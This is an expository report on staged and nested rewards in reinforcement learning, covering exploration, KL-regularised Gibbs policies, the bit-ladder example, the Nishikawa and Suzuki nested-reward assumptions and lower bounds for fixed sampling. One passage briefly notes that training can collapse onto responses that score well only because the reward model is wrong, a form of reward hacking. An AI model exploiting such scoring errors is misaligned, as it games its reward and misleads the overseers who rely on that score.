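# Rewards That Unlock in Stages: Exploration and Learnability in Reinforcement Learning

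## Rewards, policies and why exploration is costly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving a numerical score, called the reward, for what it does. A chess program may receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a language model may receive 1 when a checker accepts its answer to a math problem. The reward does not describe a better action, so the program has to find one by trying, and it learns only about what it tries.

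A staged reward has several components, called stages, that become available in order. A program can detect or collect the second stage only after it has dealt with the first. Nishikawa and Suzuki (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards*, use mathematical proof as their motivating example. Someone must find the right theorem to invoke before they can see which transformation makes it apply. In the paper's formal version, the nested reward, each stage is detectable only in a small region around the best point of the previous stage.

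A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the general setting, where an agent takes a series of actions, each of which can change its situation, and the aim is to find a policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Much of the theory of staged rewards uses a simpler case, where the situation is a prompt x, the entire response y is a single action, and r(x, y) is its reward. A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

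Regret is the gap between the best achievable value of the objective and the learned policy's value. If the best policy earns 10 on average and the learned one earns 7, the regret is 3. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, sum this gap over every round of learning, which makes sense when each round is a patient receiving a treatment. Nishikawa and Suzuki measure it once, on the final policy after training, and this report does the same unless otherwise noted.

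### Exploration and the source of the data

A greedy learner, which always chooses the option with the highest average reward so far, can get stuck on the worse option. Foster and Rakhlin show this with two options. Option A always gives a reward of 1/2. Option B gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. If the learner tries each option once and then chooses greedily, there is a 1/4 chance that its one trial of B gives 0. In that case it chooses A forever and loses an average of 1/4 per round compared with choosing B, because it never tries B again and so can't correct its estimate.

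Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best to learn what reward they give. The learner gives up some reward in the meantime and uses observations, which are hard to get in large numbers when a human or a slow checker supplies the score. With A unrelated options and T rounds, the best possible total regret grows like √(AT). The average regret per round is then about √(A/T), which stays large until there are many more rounds than options. Ten binary choices make 1,024 options and fifty make more than 10¹⁵, so a learner that treats every combination as a separate option cannot feasibly learn long tasks.

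The choice of which policy generates the attempts therefore matters a great deal. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes the behaviour policy, which produces the data by acting, from the target policy, which training improves. In on-policy sampling they are the same policy, and its current version produces each new batch of data, so the data change as the policy does. In fixed sampling, the opposite extreme, one policy that never changes produces all the data, as when a company collects responses from a base model, pays people to score them, and trains only on that collection.

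Large training systems are only approximately on-policy. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) describes systems in which worker machines generate long responses with a slightly outdated copy of the model being trained. Even with identical parameters, the generation and training software can compute slightly different probabilities. For staged rewards, this lag matters less than whether the model generating the data is updated at all, because a copy that is a few updates behind still picks up the new behaviors the trained model learns.

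### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

Reward training for language models usually begins with a model that already writes fluently. That starting model is the reference policy, written π₀ below. Most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), subtract a penalty for moving away from it. For a policy π and a prompt x, the objective is

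J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − ρ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the responses y that π generates for x. The number ρ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more probability to responses that are rare under π₀. For example, if π₀ sets each of ten bits by a fair coin flip and π always produces the same ten-bit string, the divergence is 10 · log 2, about 6.93. With ρ = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.69.

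For ρ above zero, exactly one policy maximises this objective. It is the Gibbs policy:

G(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / ρ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r(x, y) / ρ). It then divides by Z(x), the average of exp(r(x, y) / ρ) under the reference policy, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here ρ acts as a temperature. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by about 2.7 when ρ = 1, and by about 22,000 when ρ = 0.1.

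Solving the Gibbs policy's formula for the reward gives r = ρ · log(G / π₀) + ρ · log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves J(π) = ρ · log Z(x) − ρ · KL(π ‖ G), which Zhang states for every policy. The regret on one prompt is therefore ρ times the KL divergence of the learned policy from the Gibbs policy. This regret is measured on the penalised objective, so it can mislead anyone who cares only about reward. When the penalty is strong, the best policy stays close to the reference, and *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) warns that an algorithm with excellent regularised regret may do poorly on ordinary regret.

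The penalty guards against errors in the reward. Without it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score well only because the scoring model is wrong about them. The penalty also means that a response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the teams behind the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo among those who leave the penalty out.

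### Critics

The Gibbs formula needs the reward of every response, but a learner has seen the rewards of only a few. A function approximator estimates the rest. It is a function with adjustable parameters, usually a neural network. Training fits the parameters to known examples so that the function can estimate outputs for new inputs. A critic is a function approximator that predicts reward.

Nishikawa and Suzuki combine these pieces in a loop. The current policy generates responses, and the learner observes noisy rewards for them. The learner fits a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to those rewards by least squares. It then uses the predictions of this Transformer, called the critic, to update a running estimate of the reward. The Gibbs policy for the new estimate generates the next batch of responses. The critic also scores unfinished responses by predicting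 the average reward if the reference policy completed the rest.

A critic's measured accuracy depends on which responses it is tested on. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, point out that a small average error on responses from the reference policy does not guarantee a good Gibbs policy. The exponential magnifies errors where predicted reward is high, and most of the new policy's responses will come from that region.

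### The bit ladder

A small example makes these costs easy to compute. In the bit ladder, a policy must set k bits, and an unknown target string fixes the correct value of each. A random policy gets each bit right with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The same task can carry three different payoffs:

| Payoff | Rule | Random policy's expected reward | Value for k = 10 | Best possible for k = 10 |
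|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | One point per correct bit, regardless of the others | k/2 | 5 | 10 |
| Staged | One point per correct bit, only if all earlier bits are correct | 1 − 2⁻ᵏ | 0.999 | 10 |
| Outcome-only | One point, only if all k bits are correct | 2⁻ᵏ | 0.00098 | 1 |

Under the staged reward, a random policy earns the first point with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and the i-th with probability 2⁻ⁱ, so its expected reward over k bits is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Increasing the number of bits from 10 to 100 raises the best possible reward from 10 to 100, but the random policy's expected reward stays just below 1.

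All three payoffs are standard test problems in the theory of search algorithms, under the names OneMax, LeadingOnes and Needle. Doerr (2018), in *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, surveys how many strings the best possible algorithm has to try, on average and for the least favourable target, before it hits the target:

- With the additive payoff, the number lies between about k/log₂ k and twice that for large k. The learner can even draw all the informative strings at random in advance and work out the target afterwards.
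- With the staged payoff, about k/2 tries suffice if the learner knows the order of the bits. It starts from a random string, reads off a score of j, flips bit j + 1, and repeats. Half of the remaining bits are already right by luck. But no string carries any information about a later bit until every bit before it is correct, so each try has to build on the last.
- With the outcome-only payoff, the number is (2ᵏ + 1)/2, or 512.5 for ten bits. No algorithm beats guessing without repetition.

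A realistic learner would need more tries than the first two figures suggest, because those figures are for algorithms that know the payoff rule and exploit it perfectly. According to *The (1+1) Elitist Black-Box Complexity of LeadingOnes* (2016), a plain evolutionary algorithm, which mutates a single string at random and keeps the better version, needs on the order of k² tries on the staged payoff, still far fewer than 2ᵏ.

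The outcome-only figure assumes that the learner sees only the reward. Foster and Rakhlin discuss a similar problem, the combination lock, in which one wrong action ends the attempt and only a full run of H correct actions earns a reward. Choosing actions uniformly at random also takes on the order of 2ᴴ attempts here. But algorithms that add a bonus for rarely tried actions solve the lock in a number of attempts polynomial in H, because the learner can see how far along the chain it got and doesn't need intermediate rewards to track its progress.

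The Gibbs policy can work for all three payoffs. With ten bits, a random reference policy and temperature 1, it produces the full correct string with probability 0.044 under the additive payoff, 0.43 under the staged payoff and 0.0027 under the outcome-only payoff. The probability is higher under the staged payoff than the additive one because an early mistake forfeits every later point, which makes flawed strings less likely. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the outcome-only probability to 0.96. A learner that already knew the reward could therefore compute a good policy, so the main difficulty is discovering the reward.

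A critic can predict rewards accurately on random strings and still produce a policy that falls well short of the maximum reward. Suppose a critic trained on random strings predicts the staged payoff of the first five bits perfectly but has learned nothing about the last five. On strings from the random policy, its mean squared error is only 0.08, and it accounts for about 96 percent of the variation in reward. A policy that follows this critic at a very low temperature sets the first five bits correctly and the last five at random, earning about 5.97 out of 10 points on average.

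### Sparse and staged are different properties

A reward is sparse when almost every attempt earns nothing, and staged when some components stay out of reach until the learner has resolved others. The outcome-only ladder is sparse, since 1,023 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings earn nothing, but it is not staged, since its reward has a single component. The staged ladder is not sparse, because half of all random strings earn at least one point. The additive ladder is neither sparse nor staged. A reward would be both if it gave one point for getting the first ten bits right and a second point for getting the next ten right as well. A random policy would earn the first point about once in a thousand attempts and the second about once in a million.

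Sparseness and staging cause trouble at different times. With a sparse reward, the learner is stuck from the start, and this is visible in the average reward. With a staged reward, the average rises quickly at first while the later components stay hidden. In the bit-string example, a learner guessing at random can tell whether the tenth bit is right only when the first nine are correct, which happens once in 512 attempts. Making the reward more frequent helps with sparseness, but the staged scheme already gives a reward on every second attempt, and that doesn't make its last bits easier to find.

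These numbers leave three questions open. The first is how staging affects exploration, including how quickly the late stages become unreachable for a fixed sampling policy and how many observations an adaptive learner needs. The second is why a policy that trains on its own attempts should concentrate where the next stage lies, when early reward could equally lead it elsewhere. The third is what neural networks can actually learn. Nishikawa and Suzuki assume that training finds the best-fitting critic exactly and do not analyse the optimisation, so a count of sufficient observations does not yet establish that gradient training would discover the stages.

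## What it means for reward components to unlock in sequence

Each stage of the staged bit ladder is a single bit that is either right or wrong, while each stage of Nishikawa and Suzuki's nested reward is a function with high and low regions.

This requires every response to have a position. In the one-dimensional case, a response is an endless string of bits and its position is a point on a line. The first bit determines whether the point lies in the left or right half of the line, the second bit does the same within that half, and so on. Responses that begin with the same bits therefore lie close together. With several dimensions, successive bits halve each dimension in turn.

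The stages then go on top of one another:

1. A first function, g₁, covers the whole space. The first cell is a small block around its highest point.
2. A second function, g₂, shrunk to fit the first cell, adds to the reward inside that cell and contributes nothing outside it. The second cell is a smaller block around the highest point of g₂.
3. A third function covers the second cell in the same way, and the construction continues forever, with each cell inside the one before.

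The reward of a response y is

f(y) = c₁h₁(y) + c₂h₂(y) + c₃h₃(y) + …

where hᵢ is the function gᵢ after shrinking and cᵢ is the weight of stage i. The weights are proportional to i^(−γ) and sum to 1. The number γ must be greater than 1, because otherwise the weights would add up to infinity. Many papers use the same letter for a discount factor, which makes rewards count less the later they arrive. Here γ only sets how quickly the stages shrink in importance. With γ = 1.1, the stages after the tenth still hold about 75 percent of the total weight. With γ = 2 they hold about 6 percent, and with γ = 3 about 0.4 percent.

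Cells always come from repeated halving, and the zoom depth is the number of halvings between one cell and the next. A zoom depth of 2 makes each cell a quarter as wide as the previous one.

### An example with three stages

Let the line run from 0 to 64, with a zoom depth of 2 and γ = 2. The three weights are then 1, 1/4 and 1/9, leaving out the constant that makes all the weights sum to 1.

- Stage 1 rises in a straight line from 0 at point 0 to 1 at point 40, then falls back to 0 at point 64. Its peak lies in the third quarter of the line, so the first cell runs from 32 to 48.
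- Stage 2 exists only between 32 and 48. It stays at 0 until 36, rises to 1 at 38 and returns to 0 at 40. It then dips to −1/2 at 44 and is back at 0 at 48. The second cell runs from 36 to 40.
- Stage 3 has the same shape as stage 2 at a quarter of the width, between 36 and 40. It peaks at 37.5 and dips to its lowest value at 39. The third cell runs from 37 to 38.

| Point | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total reward |
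|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.500 | locked | locked | 0.500 |
| 44 | 0.833 | −0.125 | locked | 0.708 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0 | locked | 1.000 |
| 39 | 0.975 | 0.125 | −0.056 | 1.044 |
| 38 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0 | 1.200 |
| 37.5 | 0.938 | 0.188 | 0.111 | 1.236 |

If a learner tries only points outside the first cell, its rewards form a single hill with straight sides, and it cannot tell from them that a second stage exists. The best response is 37.5, which is not the best point for either stage 1 or stage 2. Moving there from 38 lowers the reward from the first two stages by 0.075 but raises the reward from the third by 0.111.

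Every response in the third cell begins with 100101, which is 37 in binary. A response that begins with 0 lies below 32, so no choice of later bits can put it in that cell.

### The four assumptions

The definition alone allows a stage to be completely flat, or so minor that the best response ignores it. Nishikawa and Suzuki rule out these cases with four assumptions, labelled A1 to A4.

A1 limits how high and how steep the functions can be. The first function takes values between 0 and 1, and the later ones between −1 and 1. In its simplest form, the smoothness condition is |g(u) − g(v)| ≤ λ · |u − v|^α for any two points u and v, with α at most 1. Each function must also fade to zero at the edge of its cell. A1 therefore excludes rewards that jump, such as the bit ladder, where flipping one bit can add a full point, so the bit ladder is a staged reward but not a nested one. The limit λ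 applies before the functions are shrunk to fit their cells, so the stages can still become steeper as the cells get smaller. In the example, stage 1 climbs by 0.025 per unit of distance and stage 3 by 0.222, even though stage 3 has only a ninth of stage 1's weight.

A2 requires the highest value of every function to be at least some fixed positive number, c_min. This rules out stages with nothing to gain. The rewards in a flat stage would not indicate where the next cell lies, so a learner could advance only by luck.

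A3 requires the cells to be small because the earlier stages still vary inside a cell, and that variation can outweigh the gain from the next stage. Suppose the peak of stage 3 in the example were at 36.5 instead of 37.5. The total reward there would be 0.913 + 0.063 + 0.111, or about 1.086. That is less than the 1.200 available at point 38, so the best response would skip the third stage. In a smaller cell, the first two stages would hardly vary, and the third stage would be worth having wherever its peak was.

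The exact condition is

3^γ · 2^(−βℓ) ≤ min{1/2, c_min/(8λ)}

where ℓ is the smallest zoom depth and β is the smaller of α and 1. The paper's own illustration uses a zoom depth of 2, like the example above, which makes the stages easy to draw but is far too shallow. To see why, take the most favourable case, β = 1. Each function has to climb from zero at the edge of its cell to at least c_min, and no point is more than half a cell's width from the edge, so c_min can be at most λ/2. The right-hand side is then at most 1/16. On the left, 3^γ is greater than 3, so a zoom depth of 2 gives more than 3/4. The smallest zoom depth that can satisfy the condition is 6, which makes each cell at most 1/64 as wide as the last.

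The functions in the example are steeper than they need to be and require a zoom depth of 10. The example still has its best response in the right place because its peaks happen to be well placed. A3 is sufficient for every placement of the peaks, but not necessary. A3 also means that unlocking a stage takes at least six more correct bits, which partly explains why a random policy rarely reaches deep stages.

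A4 requires every function after the first to average zero over its cell. In the example, stage 2's peak and dip have equal areas, so they cancel.

### Why averages hide the later stages

When the learner queries the reward of an unfinished response, it receives the average reward over random completions, plus noise. This average is the same as the average reward over a block of the line. A4 determines how much the learner can learn from such an average.

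Blocks made by repeated halving never partly overlap, so if a block is at least as large as a later stage's cell, the cell lies entirely inside or outside it. The stage contributes nothing to the block's average in either case, because its function averages to zero over the whole cell and has no effect outside it. A stage can therefore affect the average only when the block is smaller than the stage's cell. Nishikawa and Suzuki show that for a block made by h halvings, at most the first h/ℓ stages, rounded up, can affect the average, or one stage if h is zero.

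In the example, the average rewards over the four quarters of the line are 0.200, 0.600, 0.867 and 0.333. The third quarter has the highest average, so a learner can find the first cell from these values. Stage 1 alone would also give 0.867 there, so stage 2 adds nothing to that average. Splitting the first cell into quarters gives averages of 0.850, 1.075, 0.854 and 0.688. The second quarter is now the highest, partly because stage 2 adds 0.125 to it. The learner cannot detect stage 3 until it splits the second cell as well.

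Without A4, a later stage could affect the averages before the learner reached it. If stage 2 had a peak but no dip, the average over the first cell would rise from 0.867 to 0.898. The staged bit ladder has the same problem, since a response with one correct bit and nine random ones earns about one extra point on average from the later bits.

A4 also has the less natural consequence that a response can lose reward by reaching a stage and handling it badly, because a function that averages zero and is positive somewhere must be negative somewhere else. In the example, point 44 earns 0.125 less than it would if stage 2 did not exist. A4 therefore excludes tasks in which unlocking a stage can only help.

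### What a response loses by leaving the correct path

The nested cells close in on a single best response, and the chain of cells leading to it is the correct path. A response leaves the path at stage i if it lies in the cell that unlocks stage i but misses the next, smaller cell. Nishikawa and Suzuki prove that its reward then falls short of the best possible reward by at least

(c_min/2) · (cᵢ₊₁ + cᵢ₊₂ + cᵢ₊₃ + …)

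The sum is the total weight of all the deeper stages, so a response that leaves the path loses at least a fixed fraction of that total, not only of the next stage's weight.

The proof compares the response that left the path with the best response. The best response lies very near the peak of every stage, and A2 and A3 ensure that it collects at least 7/8 of c_min times each stage's weight. The other response collects nothing from the stages after i. It may do slightly better on stages 1 to i, because the best response gives up some reward on those. But the two responses share most of their small cells, so this advantage is at most 3/8 of c_min times the weight of stage i + 1. Subtracting 3/8 from 7/8 gives the 1/2 in the formula.

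If γ = 2 and c_min = 0.5, a response that leaves at stage 1 loses at least 0.098 in reward, on a scale where the weights sum to 1, and one that leaves at stage 10 loses at least 0.014. By a matching upper bound, any response that reaches the k-th cell loses at most a constant times the total weight of the stages after k. Reaching a late stage is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a reward close to the best. The remaining weight shrinks roughly like k^(−(γ−1)), so with γ = 2 a learner has to reach a stage about twice as late to halve it.

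### Related ideas

Several other constructions in reinforcement learning also divide a task into parts. Tiered rewards rank situations from worst to best. One-way intermediate states are checkpoints that pay once. Sequential fault-intolerant planning pays only if every stage succeeds. A reward machine keeps track of what the agent has already done, and potential-based shaping adds temporary payments for progress. Three questions separate them from nested rewards:

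| Idea | Does partial progress pay? | Does order matter? | Can a learner see later stages early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested reward | Yes, with less weight on later stages | Yes | No |
| Tiered reward | Yes, through smaller penalties | Only if the environment enforces it | Yes, if it can get there |
| One-way intermediate states | Yes, once each | Yes, because of the layout | Only if it already knows the environment |
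| Fault-intolerant planning | No | Stages run in order, but the right choices are independent | No |
| Reward machine | The designer decides | The designer decides | Yes, if it has the machine |
| Potential-based shaping | Temporarily | Not by itself | Yes, if the potential reflects them |

### Paying for partial progress

A reward that ranks outcomes correctly can easily teach the wrong behavior. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues (2022) studied a small grid with a goal, a lava square and ordinary squares. They drew 1,000 random rewards that ranked the goal above ordinary squares and ordinary squares above lava. For 90.5 percent of them, the policy that maximized the reward was worse than some other policy at both reaching the goal quickly and staying out of the lava.

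One reward function that failed gave −1 for lava, −0.9 for each step on an ordinary square and 0 for the goal. The discount factor, written δ here to distinguish it from γ, was 0.9. Wandering forever gives a discounted return of −0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −9, while stepping into lava gives −1 and ends the episode. A policy can therefore do better by stepping into the lava than by taking a long walk.

A tiered reward avoids this. The designer sorts the possible situations, called states, into k tiers from worst to best. Every state in tier i gives the same reward rᵢ at each step, and the rewards satisfy

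r₁ < r₂/(1 − δ) < r₃/(1 − δ)² < … < r_k/(1 − δ)^(k−1) ≤ 0

Dividing a tier's per-step reward by 1 − δ gives the total reward for staying there forever. A single step in one tier is therefore worse than staying forever in the next tier up. In Zhou and colleagues' illustrative six-tier grid, the rewards from the goal downwards are 0, −0.1, −2.1, −42.1, −842.1 and about −16,800.

With three tiers, the condition is slightly weaker, and the guarantee is that no other policy does at least as well as the optimal policy at every moment, on both reaching the goal early and avoiding obstacles, and better at some moment. The proof shows that each step of delay reduces both the reward for reaching the goal and the penalty for hitting an obstacle. A policy that improved on the optimal one in this way would therefore earn more reward, which is a contradiction. A similar theorem covers more tiers.

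In the experiments, tiered rewards also sped up learning. In one test, an agent had to collect four flags in sequence on a grid and then reach a goal. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates future reward, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. It learned faster with the tiered reward than with a plain penalty of 1 per step. In three environments where a neural network worked from images, the agent also learned fastest overall with the tiered reward, although it learned faster early on with another reward in one of them.

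Adding tiers did not always help. In a grid with four rooms, five tiers worked best and more slowed learning. Zhou and colleagues suspect this happened because they had rescaled all rewards to lie between −1 and 0, which left the differences among the best tiers too small for the network to distinguish. The weights of a nested reward shrink much more slowly, as a power of the stage number instead of exponentially, but they also become hard to detect eventually.

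Potential-based shaping rewards progress without changing which policy is best. The designer picks a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising each state s is. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of δ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where δ is the discount factor. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) prove that adding a reward of this form always preserves the best policies, and that no other form is guaranteed to do so without more knowledge of the environment. They also explain that some well-known failures of extra rewards come from rewards that do not have this form.

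This is because the shaping rewards cancel over an attempt. Suppose the potential in the bit ladder is the number of correct bits so far, with no discounting, and drops to 0 when the attempt ends. A policy that gets seven bits right and then makes a mistake earns seven points but loses them all at the end, whereas under the staged reward it would keep them. Unlike a staged reward, shaping therefore guides learning without changing what the policy is learning to do.

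Shaping also can't do more than a change in starting Q-values. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without it whose starting Q-values include the potential. This helps explain why learning became orders of magnitude slower than with the plain step penalty when Zhou and colleagues used the tier rewards as a potential in the flag experiment. Tier rewards are large negative numbers, so using them as a potential is like starting with very pessimistic estimates, which discourage the learner from trying new actions. Starting from very high Q-values removed much of the slowdown, though learning was still faster with the tiered reward.

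Rewards that the agent keeps can make it stop early. *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) gives an example with two flags, each worth one point, and a discount factor of 0.9. One policy takes the nearer flag after 10 steps and never reaches the other, for a discounted reward of 0.39. Another collects both, after 16 and 20 steps, for a discounted reward of only 0.34. A3 prevents the equivalent problem in a nested reward, because the next stage is always worth more than the compromise it requires.

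Frequent rewards are not necessarily rewards for progress. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained networks to find and remember an invisible path. With a reward only for finishing, one type of network succeeded 16 percent of the time. An extra reward for each step forward along the path raised the success rate to 75 percent. A reward that came about as often, but for re-entering known tiles, lowered it from 16 to 7 percent.

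### Enforcing the order

Tiers are ranked, but the agent doesn't have to reach them in order. If the environment has a shortcut from the second tier to the fifth, the agent can take it and receive the fifth tier's reward. The flag grid has an order only because its rules require one.

*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2022) makes the layout of the environment part of the definition. Each intermediate state gives a reward, and the agent can visit it at most once per attempt. In the single-path version, every route to the goal passes through all the intermediate states in the same order, as when an agent has to pick up a key before it can open a door.

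The one-visit rule keeps the agent from collecting a checkpoint's reward repeatedly instead of going to the goal. In one example without the rule, the goal gives a reward of 10 and a checkpoint gives 100 on every visit, so the agent gets the most reward by staying at the checkpoint forever. Even with the rule, the agent may take a longer route if there are several. In a maze with locked doors, each key and each opened door gave 2 points. When the goal gave 10, the agent settled on a 24-step route that passed more keys and doors, but when the goal gave 1,000, it took close to the minimum of 12 steps.

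Another way to enforce an order is to give the reward a memory. A reward machine, as *RM-VLM* (2026) defines it, has a finite set of internal states, rules for moving between them when certain events happen, and a reward for each move. For the ten-bit ladder, twelve states are enough: one for each number of correct bits from 0 to 10, and one for failure. The machine produces the staged reward if every correct bit earns a point, and the outcome-only reward if only the last one does. The order is the same in both cases, so it can be chosen separately from which bits earn points.

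*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives a mining example in which the agent has to find equipment and collect ore. The reward machine gives nothing until the final step, when it gives a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum. A nested reward has infinitely many stages, and a finite reward machine can distinguish only finitely many of them, so it can at best approximate a nested reward.

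*On Sequential Fault-Intolerant Process Planning* (Kaczmarczyk, Choo and colleagues, 2025) considers a process with m stages and several possible actions at each. The reward is 1 if every stage succeeds and 0 otherwise. The stages run in order but do not depend on one another, so an action's chance of success at stage 3 is the same whatever the learner chose at stage 2. In a nested reward, by contrast, stage 3 exists only inside one particular cell of stage 2, so no choice at stage 3 is good regardless of the choice at stage 2.

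### Seeing later stages early

In fault-intolerant planning, a failed attempt shows the learner which stage failed first. When each action either always works or always fails, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret is on average at most half the number of failing actions. The ten-bit ladder has one wrong value per bit, so the learner would make about 5 failed attempts in total. With the outcome-only payoff and no information about where an attempt failed, the average is 511.5 failed attempts.

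At each stage, the algorithm tries untested actions at random until one works, then uses that action from then on. When success is random, the learner can run a separate standard bandit algorithm at each stage, and the total regret is at most about the sum of the stages' regrets. Both methods rely on the stages being independent, because what the learner has found out about one stage has to remain true when it changes its action at another.

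A learner can predict even more if it has the reward function itself. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that someone usually has to program the reward, so the learner might as well see the code. It can then work out from a single experience what reward it would have received in each of the reward machine's internal states, including ones it has never reached. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a version of Q-learning that uses the reward machine this way finds the best policy when it can store a separate value for every state and action. By contrast, the learner in Nishikawa and Suzuki's setting knows how quickly the weights shrink, but not where the cells are or what the functions look like.

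The theory of one-way intermediate states also assumes more knowledge than a learner has under a nested reward. Zhai and colleagues count sweeps of value iteration, which requires knowing where every action leads and updates the estimate of every state in each sweep. Information about a reward spreads one step per sweep, so a reward only at the goal requires as many sweeps as there are steps from the start to the goal. Checkpoints on a single path reduce this to the longest gap between neighboring checkpoints, because information spreads from all of them at once. In a 4-by-4 grid, two checkpoints reduce the number of sweeps from 8 to 3.

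This saves computation but not exploration, because the method can use the last checkpoint from the first sweep onwards. A learner that has to reach each checkpoint before it sees the reward has a harder problem, but checkpoints still helped such learners in experiments. After 36 training episodes in a small maze, Q-learning reached the goal in all 100 trials with intermediate rewards and in 10 of 100 without them. However, a small maze is easy to explore by chance, unlike a chain of cells each 1/64 as wide as the last.

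### How well a mathematical proof fits

Nishikawa and Suzuki's motivating example is a mathematical proof, which partly fits the nested reward. If the overall approach is wrong, work on later details is wasted, just as later bits earn nothing once a response has left the path. A grader who reads the whole attempt can also give credit for a good start.

The model poorly represents theorems that can be proved in several ways. For example, there are many complete proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but a nested reward has exactly one best response. If two points of the first function are equally high, a fixed rule picks one of them, and only the cell around that point contains a second stage. Even two wordings of the same proof can end up far apart, because a difference in the first few words puts them in different blocks.

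The model does not fit backtracking either. People and language models often start on one approach and switch to another when it fails. In the model, the opening of a response fixes the region it lies in, so a response that starts with a mistake can never get back to the path, even if it later corrects the mistake. To accommodate backtracking, the reward would have to ignore the abandoned part, for example by scoring only the final version of the proof.

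A further limitation is that the weights shrink, so an error at a late stage reduces a nested reward only slightly. In a real proof, a single wrong sign near the end can invalidate the whole argument, and a checker that accepts only complete proofs gives no credit for choosing the right theorem. The nested reward is closer to an exam marking scheme that gives most of the points for the main idea and fewer for each further detail.

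## Why a fixed sampling policy rarely reaches the later stages

Under a fixed policy, the chance of landing in a cell shrinks at every stage. If each cell is a quarter as wide as the one before, a random response lands in the first cell with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/16, and in the tenth with probability 4⁻¹⁰, about one in a million. The eleventh stage is detectable only inside the tenth cell, so random sampling needs about a million attempts, on average, to produce one observation that depends on it, and four times as many for each further stage.

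Quarter-width cells are wider than A3 permits. With a zoom depth of 6, the smallest possible, a random response has about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of landing in the tenth cell. A million random responses would land in the third cell about four times, and there is a 6 percent chance that any of them would reach the fourth. These figures are for one dimension. In d dimensions, with zoom depth ℓ, the k-th cell has probability 2^(−dℓk).

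Querying unfinished responses doesn't help the learner reach later stages, because the rewards from those stages average to zero over their cells. If a response misses the tenth cell, the eleventh stage has no effect on the average reward of any block containing that response, no matter how many of the response's bits the learner keeps.

### The lower bound for fixed sampling

Nishikawa and Suzuki derive from this a limit on every learner that samples uniformly. In each of n rounds, a prompt is drawn at random from a set of M, and the reference policy generates a response by flipping fair coins. The learner may look at the response before deciding how long a prefix to query. It may also reuse old data, fit any model and output any policy at the end. But the rewards of different prompts are unrelated, so each prompt has only about n/M useful observations.

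Their Theorem 5 has two parts. In the first, regularization is weak, meaning that ρ is at most a constant times (log(en/M))^(−γ), where e is about 2.718. For the least favourable reward, the regret of even the best such learner is then at least

C · (log(en/M))^(−(γ−1))

where C is a positive constant that does not depend on n, M or ρ. With γ = 2, going from a thousand observations per prompt to a million lowers this bound by 47 percent. With γ = 1.1, it lowers the bound by 6 percent. The bound holds even if every reward observation is free of noise, so more accurate graders would not remove it.

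The second part covers noisy observations and every ρ below some constant. The regret is then at least

C · ρ · min{1, [(n/M) · ρ^(2+1/γ) · exp(−c₀ρ^(−1/γ))]^(−2α/(2α+d))}

where α is the smoothness of the stages and c₀ is another positive constant. With enough data, the regret can fall as a power of n, but the exponential factor acts as a discount on the number of observations. A learner that samples from its own improving policy reaches the same power of n without that factor.

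The discount depends on ρ^(−1/γ) because roughly that many stages matter. At temperature ρ, the Gibbs policy barely responds to reward differences much smaller than ρ, and the weights i^(−γ) exceed ρ only for the first ρ^(−1/γ) stages. With γ = 2, this is about 10 stages when ρ = 0.01 and about 100 when ρ = 0.0001. To learn the last of these stages, a fixed sampler has to land in cells of roughly that depth, and their probability shrinks exponentially with depth. The logarithmic regime therefore lasts until the number of observations per prompt is exponential in ρ^(−1/γ).

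### How the proof works

The proof of the first part uses a family of rewards in which every stage peaks in one of two small, disjoint places. These places are fixed for all stages except stage k, whose place is chosen by a fair coin flip. Let v be the probability that a random response lands in the cell where stage k is visible. For a given prompt, the probability that none of the n rounds produces a response in that cell is (1 − v/M)ⁿ.

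When that happens, the learner's entire record is the same for heads and tails. Its final policy therefore cannot depend on the coin. The two candidate cells do not overlap, so every response misses at least one of them, and missing the correct one costs at least c_min/2 times the total weight of the stages after k. Averaging over the coin halves this loss, which gives

regret ≥ (c_min/4) · (cₖ₊₁ + cₖ₊₂ + …) · (1 − v/M)ⁿ

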